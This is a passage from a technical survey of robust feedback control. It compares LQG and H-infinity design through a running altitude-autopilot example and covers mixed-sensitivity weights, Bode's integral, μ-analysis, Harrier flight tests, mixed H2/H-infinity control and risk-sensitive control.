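S is the factor by which feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance on the plant's output. In the running example, the height error is w/s without the autopilot and Sw/s with it, where S = s/(s + k). T is, up to sign, the gain from sensor noise to the output. It also determines how much model error the loop tolerates. If the plant's relative error is at most |W_m| at each frequency and doesn't change the number of unstable poles, the small-gain argument guarantees stability when |W_m T| < 1 at every frequency.

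The definitions imply that

S + T = 1.

The two functions therefore cannot both be smaller than ½ in magnitude at the same frequency. Designers usually make S small at low frequencies, where most disturbances lie, and T small at high frequencies, where sensor noise and model errors are largest. They can write the first aim as the bound ‖WS‖∞ ≤ γ, which means that |S| ≤ γ/|W| at every frequency.

### A mixed-sensitivity design

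A mixed-sensitivity design limits S together with T or a related function. Kwakernaak (1993), in *Robust Control and H∞-Optimization*, gives an example with the nominal plant P(s) = 1/s², which could represent a frictionless mass pushed by a force. The true plant is g/(s²(1 + θs)), where the gain g may differ from 1 and the actuator may respond with a small lag θ. The goal is to suppress disturbances below about 1 radian per second.

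The control law is u = −Ky, and the disturbance adds to the plant's output. The design limits both S and U = K/(1 + PK), the gain from that disturbance to the control signal. Since T = PU, limiting U also limits T.

1. Choose the disturbance filter. Kwakernaak takes W(s) = (s² + √2s + 1)/s², whose magnitude is 100 at 0.1 radians per second and close to 1 at high frequencies. S must then fall with the square of the frequency. The roots of the numerator reappear as poles of the closed loop, and Kwakernaak picked them to give a quick, well-damped response.
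2. Choose the weight on the output. It is 1 here, because W already contains the requirement on S.
3. Choose the weight on the control signal. Kwakernaak tried 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. Larger values reduce T and increase S. With 0.1, S stays small at low frequencies and has only a slight peak.
4. Find the controller that minimizes the peak over frequency of √(|SW|² + |0.1UW|²).

The result is

K(s) = 1.2586(s + 0.6197)/(1 + 0.1556s),

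with a minimum γ of 1.286. This is a proportional-derivative controller with a filter that limits its gain at high frequencies.

Neither term under the square root can exceed γ², so the designer knows that |S| is at most 1.286/|W|. At 0.1 radians per second, less than 1.3 per cent of a disturbance remains. At every frequency, |S| is at most 1.286, which keeps the Nyquist plot at least 0.78 from the point −1, and |U| is at most 12.9.

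Because γ is above 1, no controller fully meets the requirements set by the weights, but this one misses them by at most 29 per cent. In the optimal design, the quantity in step 4 has the same value at every frequency. At low frequencies nearly all of it comes from S. At very high frequencies |SW| is 1 and the control term is 0.81. To improve the loop in one frequency band, the designer has to change the weights and accept a worse result elsewhere.

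Kwakernaak then checked the controller against the true plant. The loop is stable for every positive gain g when there is no lag, and for lags up to 1.18 seconds when g = 1, slightly more than the rough prediction of 1 second. If sensor noise is a concern, the designer can make the control weight grow with frequency. Changing the weight from 0.1 to 0.1(1 + 0.1s) makes the controller's gain fall off above about 10 radians per second and raises γ to 1.383.

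An LQG designer could not use this W unchanged. It passes very fast disturbances at full strength, so the output would have infinite variance. For LQG, the filter has to fall off at high frequencies.

### Limits that no controller escapes

Some requirements are impossible for any linear controller, whichever norm the designer minimizes. If L falls off at least as fast as 1/s² at high frequencies, as it does in nearly all real loops, every stable closed loop satisfies Bode's sensitivity integral:

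∫ ln|S(jω)| dω = π Σ Re(pᵢ).

The integral is over all positive frequencies, and the sum is over the unstable poles pᵢ of L. If L has no unstable poles, the integral is zero, so frequencies where feedback reduces disturbances must be balanced by others where it amplifies them. Dahleh and colleagues call this the waterbed effect.

The running example escapes this because it assumes that the aircraft responds instantly. L = k/s then falls off only as 1/s, and |s/(s + k)| is below 1 at every frequency. Suppose instead that k = 2 and the response has a lag of half a second, so that L = 2/(s(0.5s + 1)). Then |S| exceeds 1 at all frequencies above 1.41 radians per second. It peaks at 1.47 near 2.3 radians per second, where gusts move the aircraft 47 per cent more with the autopilot than without it.

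The integral of ln |S| over frequency is fixed, so reducing disturbances in one band means amplifying them in another. Suppose a designer wants to reduce disturbances by 90 per cent at all frequencies up to 1 radian per second, and the loop has no effect above 5. The reduction contributes −ln 10, or −2.3, and the band from 1 to 5 must offset it, so |S| must reach at least 1.78 somewhere in that band. If the plant also has an unstable pole at 1, the band must supply a further π, and the minimum peak rises to 3.9. These peaks depend on the limited bandwidth, because, as Doyle and colleagues point out, the area formula alone does not force a peak. A loop with unlimited bandwidth could spread a small amplification over a wide range of frequencies.

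Zeros and poles in the right half-plane impose further limits. At such a zero z of the plant, L = 0 and therefore S(z) = 1. The peak of a stable function on the imaginary axis is at least as large as its magnitude anywhere in the right half-plane, so

‖WS‖∞ ≥ |W(z)|.

The designer can use this to check a weight before computing a controller. If |W(z)| is 3, no controller can achieve a γ below 3. At an unstable pole p, T(p) = 1, which gives a similar bound on the weighted T.

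A plant with both is harder still. With one real zero z and one real pole p, the peaks of |S| and |T| are both at least

(z + p)/|z − p|.

For a pole at 1 and a zero at 2, this factor is 3, and if the zero moves to 1.2, it is 11. Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum apply the formula to a pendulum balanced upright on a cart. If the controller measures only the cart's position, and the pendulum has a tenth of the cart's mass, the peak of |T| is at least 42. A relative model error of 2.4 per cent can then make the loop unstable. Measuring the position of the pendulum's top instead removes the zero, and with it this factor. Similarly, a stick that is easy to balance on the palm while watching its top is impossible to balance while watching only its bottom.

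### Several model errors at once

Weights can also describe the likely size of model errors, but a bound on size alone often includes errors that cannot occur. Kwakernaak gives the example of a single uncertain parameter, where a bound large enough to cover the parameter's whole range also covers many other changes to the plant, including ones that add new dynamics. The stability test may then fail even though the parameter itself can never destabilize the loop.

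The same happens when separate errors in different components are treated as one unstructured block. Suppose that two errors, δ₁ and δ₂, act in different places, and that at some frequency the map H from the error outputs back to the error inputs has rows (0, 10) and (0.1, 0). The loop reaches the edge of instability when

det(I − HΔ) = 1 − δ₁δ₂ = 0,

where Δ is the diagonal matrix of the two errors. At least one of them must therefore reach size 1. But the largest singular value of H is 10, so the small-gain test guarantees stability only for errors below 0.1. It has to allow for an error that leaks signal from one component into the other, and a leak of 0.1 would indeed be enough. If the components have no such connection, the test understates the tolerance tenfold. If a leak is possible, as in the two-input example of Lehtomaki and colleagues, the cautious answer is the right one.

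The structured singular value, μ, removes this pessimism. It is the reciprocal of the size of the smallest error that has the permitted structure and destabilizes the loop. Here μ is 1, while the largest singular value is 10. The designer can include performance by adding the fictitious model error described earlier as one more block.

No known method computes μ exactly and efficiently when there are many blocks, so software computes an upper bound. It multiplies H by a diagonal matrix D on the left and by D⁻¹ on the right, which amounts to changing the units of the signals. This changes the largest singular value but does not affect separate errors in separate components. With D = diag(0.1, 1), the scaled matrix has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), and its largest singular value is 1, which equals μ.

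In *40 years of robust control* (2014), a workshop that Doyle gave with other researchers, Gary Balas described how designers use this bound to find a controller, in a procedure called D-K iteration:

1. Hold D fixed and compute an H-infinity controller K for the scaled plant.
2. Hold K fixed and find the best D at each of a large number of frequencies.
3. Fit a stable transfer function to these values of D, include it in the plant, and return to step 1.

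Every fitted D adds states to the scaled plant, and therefore to the controller. More seriously, the iteration may not even reach a local minimum. In an example by Doyle and Chu, the number Q represents the controller, the number d represents the scaling, and the aim is to minimize the largest singular value of the matrix with rows (−1, d) and (Q/d, 1). For a given Q the best d is √Q, and for a given d the best Q is d². An iteration that starts from Q = 1 therefore gives d = 1, then Q = 1 again, and the largest singular value stays at 1.41, although reducing Q and d together would bring it as close to 1 as desired.

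Balas nevertheless reported that the procedure seems to work well on many engineering problems. The listed applications include flight control for the space shuttle and the B-2 bomber, compact disc players at Philips, active suspension at Ford and thin-film manufacturing at 3M.

### Loop-shaping and the Harrier

H-infinity loop-shaping needs fewer weights. The designer chooses the loop gain in the classical way, and the optimization then makes the loop robust. Keith Glover, a co-author of the 1989 H-infinity formulas, presented these steps at the 2014 workshop:

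1. Scale the inputs and outputs so that a unit change in each is about equally important.
2. Plot the plant's singular values against frequency.
3. Put a filter in front of the plant to give these curves the desired shape, usually high at low frequencies and low at high frequencies.
4. Compute the controller K that maximizes a stability margin b for the shaped plant. If b is below about 0.2, change the filter and repeat.
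5. Use the filter and K together as the controller.

The margin b, which lies between 0 and 1, is the reciprocal of the H-infinity norm of the map from disturbances at the plant's input and output to the signals at those two points. For a loop with one input and one output, it guarantees that the gain can rise by a factor of at least (1 + b)/(1 − b) and that the phase margin is at least 2 arcsin(b). A b of 0.3 guarantees a factor of 1.86 and a phase margin of 35 degrees. If the largest achievable b is small, no controller can give the chosen loop shape good margins. For the shaped plant 10(1 − s)/((s + 1)(s² + 1)), which has a zero at 1, no controller achieves a b above 0.0975, so the designer has to accept a lower gain.

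In the running example, a designer who wants the loop gain 2/s puts a gain of 2 in front of the plant 1/s. The best K is then a gain of 1, with b = 0.707 and a guaranteed phase margin of 90 degrees. The same holds for any other gain the designer chooses, so the optimization leaves that gain unchanged, even though a higher gain reduces the delay the loop can tolerate.

The best-documented flight test of the method used a Harrier, a jet that can hover by directing its engine thrust downwards. Hyde's *An H∞ loop-shaping design for the VAAC Harrier* describes research at Cambridge University from 1988 to 1993 that aimed to narrow a "huge gap" between the theory and a controller that could fly. H-infinity controllers had high order, and it was unclear how to adjust them as the flight condition changed. In *Taking H control into flight*, Hyde and Glover (1993) used loop-shaping to design a controller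 for the aircraft's longitudinal motion, and pilots tested it in a simulator. In *VSTOL first flight on an H∞ control law*, Hyde, Glover and Shanks (1995) reported successful flights on the research Harrier at Bedford. They concluded that the method was practical for plants with several inputs and outputs and could shorten design time.

Much of the difficulty lay outside the H-infinity theory. *Review of Multivariable Control Applied to the VAAC Harrier and Remaining Open Questions* (Hyde, 2006) reports that the team first switched between controllers designed for different flight conditions, but pilots in the simulator noticed the switching even after the team had smoothed it. Rewriting each controller as a state estimator with feedback gave the team a better way to vary it with flight condition. The onboard computer was also slow relative to the loop's bandwidth, so the team had to redesign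 the controller in discrete time. *Piloted Simulation and Flight Testing* adds that piloted simulation revealed effects that simulations without a pilot had missed, partly because the pilot closes another feedback loop.

The flights show that an H-infinity controller can work on a demanding aircraft, but not that the aircraft needed one. BAE Systems also designed a longitudinal controller that flew successfully on the same Harrier programme. In *Stability and Control of STOVL Aircraft*, Fielding and Lodge (2000) describe controlling such aircraft by first separating pitch, height rate and ground speed, then typically using a proportional-plus-integral controller for each. They worry that highly automated design tools leave engineers with less insight into how the aircraft behaves.

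### Whether weights bring back the guesswork

Zames argued for worst-case design partly because engineers rarely know the exact spectrum of a disturbance. Critics can reply that a weighting filter amounts to an assumed spectrum, and that designers often guess it. Several sources support this. In an example on steering a ship, Kwakernaak "tentatively" sets the control weight to 0.01 and relies on experience to predict γ. Hyde recalls that the Harrier team learned more about selecting weights from the application itself. Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum call the older, manual form of loop-shaping "a craft requiring experience for mastery".

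Some weights don't describe the disturbance. In the mixed-sensitivity design above, Kwakernaak chose the numerator of W to place the closed-loop poles rather than to match the spectrum of a real disturbance. This resembles loop transfer recovery, where LQG designers add fictitious noise to improve the margins. The bound γ still holds in such cases, but it has little to do with the disturbances the plant will meet.

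Other weights come from measurement. Balas recommends deriving the weight for sensor noise from laboratory tests or the manufacturer's data. For a fighter pilot's commands, Balas uses a filter with a gain of 3 and a bandwidth of 2 hertz, because the stick moves at most 3 inches and pilots can move it at up to about 2 hertz. In the ship example, Kwakernaak had parameter values for five operating conditions, plotted the model error for each and chose a weight that covered them all. Without control, the ship was stable in some conditions and unstable in others. Kwakernaak calculated the closed-loop poles directly, instead of relying on the weights, and confirmed that the finished controller kept the loop stable in all five.

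Other weights reflect the designer's preferences, such as how much error is acceptable, rather than guesses about the world. LQG designers make the same kind of choice when they pick Q and R.

A worst-case design tolerates an underestimate in W about as well as an LQG design does. If the real disturbance can be twice as large as W allows at every frequency, the H-infinity bound on the error doubles. If the real noise has up to four times the assumed power at every frequency, the root-mean-square error of an LQG design also at most doubles. An LQG designer can therefore get similar protection by overestimating the spectrum. The H-infinity bound adds protection against a disturbance that concentrates its energy at the loop's most sensitive frequency.

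The criticism is therefore largely right about disturbances, since with either method the designer must know roughly which frequencies contain most of their power. It is weaker for model errors. To set a weight on model error, the designer needs only an upper limit on that error, and the weight then allows a guarantee of stability that no choice of noise spectrum in LQG provides. MacMillan and McCuller's 2026 design for LIGO's mirrors uses an LQG cost for disturbances and adds an H-infinity bound for model errors.

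## What each guarantee promises and what it costs

An LQG controller and an H-infinity controller each come with a theorem, but the two theorems range over different things. LQG's theorem fixes the plant and the noise model and ranges over controllers. For every stabilizing controller K that uses the same measurements,

E[|z|²] under the LQG controller ≤ E[|z|²] under K.

The H-infinity theorem fixes the controller and ranges over disturbances. If the plant starts at rest, then for every w of finite energy,

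‖z‖₂ < γ‖w‖₂.

LQG control gives the best average performance of any controller, provided that the noise model is right. If the real noise has a different spectrum, neither this guarantee nor the predicted performance still holds. H-infinity control gives a bound that needs no noise model, but another controller may give smaller errors against most of the disturbances that actually occur. The bound also does not indicate typical performance, because it does not specify which disturbances are typical.

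### White noise that is not Gaussian

The LQG controller remains the best linear controller when the noise is white but not Gaussian, because the expected quadratic cost of a linear controller depends only on the means and covariances of the noise. *Optimal Infinite-Horizon Mixed H2/H∞ Control* (Malik, Kargin and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines the H2 cost for any white process.

However, the distribution of the errors can change completely, so an engineer who cares about large errors can't rely on the average cost alone. In the running example with k = 1 and Gaussian white noise, the height error has a variance of 0.5, and the aircraft is essentially never more than 5 metres off. Suppose instead that the air is still except for sudden gusts, about one every 100 seconds, each moving the aircraft 10 metres up or down at random. This noise is also white, with the same intensity, and the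 variance is again 0.5, but the aircraft spends about 0.7 per cent of its time more than 5 metres off.

With noisy measurements, a nonlinear controller may also beat LQG. Suppose that, in the version of the example with one command per second, w is +1 or −1 with equal probability and the altimeter error is uniform between −0.9 and 0.9 metres. Given the current height, the next height is one of two values 2 metres apart, and one reading is enough to tell which. A controller that uses this rule always estimates the height without error, while the Kalman filter, the best linear estimator, has a mean squared error of 0.22.

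### The running example under both measures

With T again standing for the closed-loop map from w to z, both norms of the running example have short formulas. Under unit white noise, the variance p of the height error follows

dp/dt = −2kp + 1,

so it settles at 1/(2k). Since u = −kx, the average cost is

E[x² + u²] = (1 + k²)/(2k).

This is the squared H2 norm, and it is smallest at k = 1. The gain at frequency ω is √((1 + k²)/(ω² + k²)), which is largest at ω = 0, so the H-infinity norm is

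√(1 + 1/k²).

| Gain k | Average cost | Peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (LQG) | 1.000 | 1.414 |
| 1.5 | 1.083 | 1.202 |
| 2.40 (H-infinity, γ = 1.1) | 1.408 | 1.083 |
| k → ∞ | unbounded | 1 |

The first reductions in peak gain add less to the average cost than later ones. Raising k from 1 to 1.5 lowers the peak by 15 per cent and raises the average cost by 8 per cent. Raising k from 1.5 to 2.40 lowers the peak by another 10 per cent and raises the average cost by another 30 per cent. The average cost exceeds its minimum by (k − 1)²/(2k), which is tiny near k = 1, while the peak falls steadily from the start.

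Neither controller is better against every disturbance. The gain from w to z is 1 for every k at a frequency of 1 radian per second. Raising k reduces this gain at lower frequencies and increases it at higher ones. For a sinusoidal disturbance at 0.1 radians per second, the gain is 1.41 with the LQG controller and 1.08 with the H-infinity controller. At 5 radians per second, it is 0.28 with LQG and 0.47 with H-infinity.

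LQG's advantage in average cost therefore comes from the high-frequency part of the white noise. Suppose the noise has a flat spectrum up to some frequency limit and no power above it. With a limit of 1 radian per second, the average cost is 0.50 for the LQG gain (k = 1) and 0.35 for the H-infinity gain (k = 2.40), so the H-infinity gain has the lower average cost even though LQG is designed to minimize it. The two gains have the same average cost when the limit is about 2.9 radians per second. An LQG designer who knew the limit would include it in the noise model and choose a different controller.

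As k grows, the gain from w to z approaches 1 at every frequency. Paganini, in *Robust H2 Analysis for Continuous Time Systems*, objects to H-infinity designs for this reason. They lower the response at the worst frequency but allow a higher response over a wide band, and most real disturbances are broadband. Designers can correct this with weights, but Paganini considers the choice of weights largely ad hoc, because the designer is trying to use a limit on the peak to measure the response to broadband noise.

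### How the two norms limit each other

In discrete time, a bound on the peak also bounds the average cost. The frequency axis is then a finite interval of length 2π, and the squared H2 norm is a true average over it:

‖T‖₂² = (1/2π) ∫ trace(T(e^jω)ᴴT(e^jω)) dω.

The trace is the sum of the squared singular values of T. If w has m components, at most m of these values are nonzero, and none exceeds the peak gain. Therefore

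‖T‖₂² ≤ m‖T‖∞².

In discrete time, an H-infinity design therefore also bounds the average cost, which is at most mγ² under unit white noise. The bound is weak when w has many components, but it can be exact. In the version of the running example with one command per second, k = 1 minimizes the peak gain from w to z, as shown earlier. The closed loop is x(t+1) = w(t), and the gain from w to z is √2 at every frequency, so the average cost and the squared peak gain are both 2. The LQG design for this version uses k = 0.618 and has an average cost of 1.618 and a peak gain of 1.90.

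No such inequality holds in continuous time, because the frequency range is unbounded. The last row of the table shows a peak gain of 1 with an unbounded average cost. But if the loop doesn't respond above some frequency Ω, the squared H2 norm is at most mγ²Ω/π.

The reverse inequality fails in both cases, because a high peak adds almost nothing to the average if it is narrow enough. An LQG designer who wants to know the peak has to calculate it separately.

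### Choosing a point between the two

Mixed H2/H-infinity control lets the designer choose a point on this trade-off curve. In its most direct form, the problem is to

minimize ‖T‖₂ subject to ‖T‖∞ ≤ γ.

In the running example, only values of γ between 1 and 1.414 matter, because no controller can achieve a bound below 1 and the LQG controller already meets any bound above 1.414. For γ = 1.1, the smallest constant gain that meets the bound is 2.18, with an average cost of 1.320. The central H-infinity controller has a gain of 2.40 and an average cost of 1.408, so it is more cautious than the bound requires.

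A controller with memory can do better than either. One example is

K(s) = (1.86s + 1.56)/(s + 0.70), with u = −Kx.

It reacts more strongly to slow height errors, where the bound is hard to meet, than to fast ones. These are the results for the same plant:

| Controller | Peak gain | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Central H-infinity, k = 2.40 | 1.083 | 1.408 |
| Smallest constant gain, k = 2.18 | 1.100 | 1.320 |
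| K(s), one internal state | 1.100 | 1.237 |
| LQG, k = 1 (violates the bound) | 1.414 | 1.000 |

Adding more states to the controller would keep lowering the cost. Malik and colleagues cite a proof by Alexandre Megretski that whenever the bound restricts the design, the best controller has infinitely many states. A rough argument suggests why. Pushing the gain down at one isolated frequency barely raises the average cost, because a very narrow band contains almost no noise power. So if the bound does raise the average cost noticeably, the gain must sit exactly at γ over a whole band of frequencies. But the gain of a loop with finitely many states is a ratio of polynomials, which can't be constant over a band unless it is constant everywhere.

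Malik and colleagues gave the first exact solution, for discrete-time plants whose controller can see all present and past disturbances. They attach a price Λ(ω) ≥ 0 to the bound at each frequency. For a disturbance with one component, the problem becomes

max over Λ, min over K: (1/2π) ∫ |T|²(1 + Λ) dω − γ² (1/2π) ∫ Λ dω.

For a fixed Λ, the inner problem is ordinary stochastic control with a noise spectrum of 1 + Λ instead of 1. The mixed controller is therefore the stochastic optimal controller for noise with extra power at the frequencies where the bound is active. This controller has infinitely many states, but a finite set of numbers describes it completely. Malik and colleagues compute these numbers by iteration. They proved that the iteration converges for scalar systems, and it converged quickly in numerical tests on others. For practical use, they approximate the infinite-state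 controller with one of a chosen order.

### The simpler problem that designers solved first

For decades, designers mostly solved an easier substitute. According to the encyclopedia entry *Robust H2 Performance in Feedback Control*, Bernstein and Haddad proposed in 1989 to minimize an upper bound on the H2 norm that also enforces the H-infinity bound. In the running example, the upper bound is the smaller solution X of

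−2kX + 1 + k² + X²/γ² = 0.

Without the last term, X would equal the average cost. The last term raises X, and a real solution exists only if √(1 + 1/k²) ≤ γ, which is the H-infinity bound. Choosing k to minimize X gives k = X = 2.40 when γ = 1.1. This is the central H-infinity controller again. Its true average cost is 1.408, far below the upper bound of 2.40.

The substitute has practical advantages. Its solutions have no more states than the plant, and later work by Khargonekar and Rotea and by Scherer turned it into convex problems, including ones with several requirements at once. Foo and Soh (2024), in *Optimal Stochastic H Controller Synthesis via LQR Theory*, point out that the substitute does not solve the stated problem, because γ in the Riccati equation is generally not the norm that the loop achieves. In the running example with γ = 2, the LQG controller is the correct answer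 because its peak gain of 1.414 is already below the bound, but the substitute gives k = 1.15. The error raises the average cost by only 1 per cent in this case.

*Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) bounds the average cost this extra caution adds for controllers that measure the whole state and face both random noise and an opponent with limited average power. The best such controller is a central H-infinity controller whose γ depends on the noise and the opponent's power. Under random noise alone, its extra cost compared with LQR is at most proportional to 1/(γ⁴ν), where ν measures how easily the input can move the state in the direction that is hardest to control. The extra cost is also at least proportional to η²/γ⁴, where η measures how far disturbances can push the state under LQR. Robustness therefore adds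 little average cost when the input can easily move the state in every direction, and a lot when disturbances can push the state far even under LQR.

The running example shows the same dependence on γ. The central gain is k = γ/√(γ² − 1), or about 1 + 1/(2γ²) for large γ, so the extra cost (k − 1)²/(2k) is about 1/(8γ⁴). Doubling γ then cuts the extra cost to roughly a sixteenth. Lee and colleagues simulated controllers with noisy measurements and found that the penalty became more severe when a plant was both hard to steer and hard to observe.

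### Random and worst-case disturbances together

The constrained problem deals with random noise and the worst disturbance separately, but a real plant may face both at once. Doyle, Zhou and colleagues (1994), in *Mixed H2 and H∞ Performance Objectives II*, gave the plant two disturbances, a white one w₀ and one of limited power w₁, and looked for the controller that minimizes the largest value of

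power of z − γ² × power of w₁.

If the controller measures the whole state, the optimal gain is the same as in pure H-infinity control. In the running example, with γ = 1.1 and both disturbances entering where w does, the optimal value is 2.40. This value was a poor estimate of average cost in the substitute problem, but it is the exact cost, with the penalty included, when an opponent acts alongside the noise.

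In standard H-infinity control, the outside disturbance and the sensor noise share one energy limit, so they cannot both be large. Bernhardsson and Hagander (1993), in *Min-Mix Control in Discrete Time by Completion of Squares*, call this coupling unnatural, since a strong gust doesn't make an altimeter more accurate. They instead treat the sensor noise as random and the outside disturbance as the worst case, which makes their version attractive when measurements are noisy.

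The solution requires three coupled equations, whereas LQG needs two separate Riccati equations. Doyle and colleagues proposed solving them by gradually deforming an easier problem, and left an efficient algorithm to future research. Bernhardsson and Hagander also found the equations hard to solve numerically. Even their single-state example has two sets of solutions, and γ determines which is correct. For a stable plant and a large γ, the best controller ignores the measurements and applies no control. The opponent then gains nothing by acting, so reacting to the measurements would only feed sensor noise into the plant.

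The length of the task matters too. Foo and Soh show that if the worst-case disturbance has a fixed total energy and the random noise never stops, the best controller over an infinite time is plain LQR, because a finite amount of energy averages to zero over an endless run. A worst-case disturbance therefore affects the design only if the task is short or the disturbance's average power stays above zero.

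### Average cost for the worst plant

In practice, the H-infinity bound in a mixed design usually protects stability against model error, as in MacMillan and McCuller's design for LIGO's mirrors. But such a design minimizes the average cost only for the nominal plant, and the cost may be much higher when the model is wrong. Robust H2 performance, by contrast, is the highest average cost over all plants in a given set.

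Suppose that the aircraft in the running example may drift towards or away from its assigned altitude, so that

ẋ = δx + u + w,

where δ is an unknown constant between −0.5 and 0.5. The average cost is (1 + k²)/(2(k − δ)), which is highest at δ = 0.5. The LQG gain of 1 then has a cost of 2, and the H-infinity gain of 2.40 has a cost of 1.78. The gain that minimizes the worst average cost is 1.618, with a cost of 1.618. If there is no drift, this gain costs 1.118, or 12 per cent more than LQG. In this case a moderate increase in gain gives most of the protection, and the designer doesn't need to assume that the air is hostile.

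For larger plants, combining random noise with worst-case model error in one calculation is difficult, and Paganini's set description of white noise makes it possible. In *Set Descriptions of White Noise and Worst Case Induced Norms* (Paganini, 1993), a signal of length N belongs to the set if its autocorrelations r(τ) satisfy

|r(τ)| ≤ δ r(0) for every lag τ from 1 to some limit,

where δ is now a tolerance that the designer chooses. An engineer can check a recorded disturbance against this condition directly.

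A system that adds each input to the previous one, y(t) = w(t) + w(t−1), shows the effect of the tolerance. The energy of y is 2r(0) + 2r(1), so over this set its ratio to the energy of w is at most

2 + 2δ.

With δ = 0, the bound is the squared H2 norm, 2. With δ = 1, every signal passes the test, and the bound is the squared H-infinity norm, 4. In a random white signal of 10,000 samples, the relative autocorrelation at a given lag is typically about 0.01, so a tolerance of 0.03 would admit almost all such signals and give a bound of 2.06. Paganini proved that the probability that random white noise passes the test approaches 1 as the record length N grows, as long as δ shrinks more slowly than 1/√N.

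In continuous time, Paganini requires instead that the energy of the signal below each frequency grow almost in proportion to that frequency, up to a large bandwidth. As the tolerance shrinks and the bandwidth grows, the worst-case gain over this set approaches the H2 norm. The robust test then looks for a function Y(ω) such that

|T(jω)|² ≤ Y(ω)

at every frequency and for every permitted model error. The integral of Y over frequency, divided by 2π, limits the average cost. The corresponding H-infinity test requires the same limit at every frequency, whereas here the computer chooses the shape of Y through a convex problem. Paganini describes Y as a weight that the calculation finds systematically, which removes some of the ad hoc work of choosing one by hand.

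The test is exact for model errors that may vary arbitrarily over time. For constant errors it may overestimate the cost, because the worst error can differ from one frequency to another, while the true plant has only one error. Sznaier and Tierno (1998) accepted that the set-based gain approaches the H2 norm for any fixed plant, but used a very simple plant to show that the worst case over a set of plants can still be too pessimistic.

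Designing a controller for robust H2 performance remains harder than analysing one. Doyle wrote in 1996 that Paganini's results had essentially completed the cycle of research that began with LQG's poor margins, and that the main tools for the remaining design questions were in place. The encyclopedia entry is less optimistic, concluding that design "cannot be 'automated' to the degree that was once envisioned". When the model error consists of several separate parts, designers have to alternate between improving the controller and improving the bound, much as in D-K iteration.

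### When the initial error is large

So far the designer has chosen the balance between average and worst case once, before operation. Mannini, Hespanha and Rawlings, in *Disturbance Attenuation for Linear Systems*, found a control problem in which the best balance depends on the current state. Their plant is linear and runs in discrete time for a finite number of steps, and the controller measures the whole state. They minimize the largest quadratic cost that any disturbance with total energy at most α can cause.

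The best controller for this linear plant is nonlinear. In a region around the origin, it is the usual linear H-infinity controller. Outside that region, the gain changes with the state and approaches the LQR gain for very large initial states. Far from the origin, most of the cost comes from the initial error, and a disturbance of limited energy adds little. The standard H-infinity game does not capture this effect because it penalizes the opponent for disturbance energy instead of limiting that energy. The opponent can then use a disturbance twice as large when the state is twice as large, so the same gain is best everywhere.

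One of their examples is the running example with one command per second for two steps and an added penalty on the final height error. With α = 1, the H-infinity gain of 1 is optimal as long as the aircraft starts within √3, or about 1.7, metres of its assigned altitude. If it starts 4 metres too high, the best first command is a descent of 2.5 metres per second when α is close to zero and 4 metres per second once α exceeds 5.3. In another example, the H-infinity gain is 0.4 and the LQR gain is 0.1. The region around the origin where the H-infinity gain is optimal then shrinks to a single point, so that gain is never optimal for any plant with these dynamics that starts with an error.

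Mannini and colleagues find the best input using only matrix operations inside the region and a search over one number outside it. The search took 40 to 50 function evaluations for randomly generated plants with up to 65 states.

They also simulated two scalar plants, solving the problem again at every step, and compared the average cost with that of standard H-infinity control. For the plant from the running example, the saving was about 8 per cent at first and then disappeared, because disturbances could not push the state back out of the linear region. For a second plant, disturbances could push it back out, and a saving of 8 per cent persisted. The simulations favoured the new controller because, outside the linear region, they applied exactly the worst-case disturbance it was designed for, and because each new calculation reset the opponent's energy allowance. The saving under ordinary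 random noise could be different.

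## Control when the noise distribution is itself uncertain

LQG needs the exact noise distribution, while H-infinity control needs none. Engineers often have an approximate distribution, such as a turbulence model fitted to past flights. Distributionally robust control starts from this nominal distribution and surrounds it with an ambiguity set, a set of distributions any of which might be the true one. The controller then minimizes the highest expected cost over the set. The oldest method of this kind, risk-sensitive control, was first formulated by changing the cost while keeping the nominal noise distribution, and was only later recognized as distributionally robust.

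### Risk-sensitive control

Let J be the total quadratic cost of one run, which in the running example is the integral of x² + u². LQG minimizes E[J]. Risk-sensitive control minimizes

(2/θ) log E[exp(θJ/2)],

where the designer chooses θ > 0. Because of the exponential, costly runs count for more than their share. Suppose one controller always costs 1, and another costs 0 or 2 with equal probability. Their average costs are the same, but with θ = 1 the criterion is 1 for the first and 1.24 for the second. For small θ the criterion is close to E[J] + (θ/4)Var(J), so it becomes the LQG cost as θ goes to zero.

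Jacobson (1973), in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, solved the problem for a fully measured state. The best controller is linear, but its gain depends on the noise covariance, unlike the LQR gain. Whittle (1981) extended the solution to noisy measurements in discrete time and showed that modified versions of the separation theorem and the Kalman filter still apply. Whittle used the opposite sign for θ, so a negative θ means aversion to risk.

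The running example shows where the dependence on the noise comes from. The derivation follows a proof in *Generalised risk-sensitive control with full and partial state observation*. Let v be the cost so far, and look for a number P and a function of time p that make

G = exp(θ(v + Px² + p)/2)

easy to follow. Under ẋ = u + w with unit white noise, G changes at an expected rate of (θ/2)G times

x² + u² + 2Pxu + θP²x² + P + ṗ.

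The term θP²x² is new. It arises because the exponential curves upwards, so random fluctuations in Px² raise its average. Completing the square turns u² + 2Pxu into (u + Px)² − P²x². Now let p fall at the rate P, and choose P so that

1 − (1 − θ)P² = 0.

Only (u + Px)² remains. It is never negative, so no controller can make G fall on average. The best control law is u = −Px, which keeps the average of G constant. Under this law, the control objective grows by an average of P per second over a long run.

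This is the H-infinity Riccati equation for the same plant, with θ = γ⁻². The gain is 1/√(1 − θ), so γ = 1.1 corresponds to θ = 0.83 and gives the familiar gain of 2.40. At θ = 1 the equation has no solution, and the cost per second grows without bound as the run gets longer. Above θ = 1 the criterion is infinite even for short runs. With θ = 2, for example, every controller has infinite cost on any run of 1.57 seconds or more, because as J increases, the exponential grows faster than the probability falls.

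Stronger noise has the same effect as a larger θ. If the noise has intensity W, the equation becomes 1 − (1 − θW)P² = 0. With θ = 0.4, the gain is 1.29 for W = 1 and 2.24 for W = 2, and the equation has no solution when W is 2.5 or more. The LQR gain is 1 for every W.

In discrete time the change to the LQR formulas is equally small. Shaiju and Petersen's *Formulas for Discrete Time LQR, LQG, LEQG and Minimax LQG Optimal Control* presents the solutions side by side. Before each backward step of the Riccati recursion, the risk-sensitive designer replaces P with (P⁻¹ − θΣ)⁻¹, where Σ is the noise covariance. The matrix P⁻¹ − θΣ must stay positive definite. In the version of the running example with one command per second, the gain rises from 0.618 at θ = 0 to 0.88 at θ = 0.4, and it approaches 1, the gain with the lowest peak, as θ approaches 0.5.

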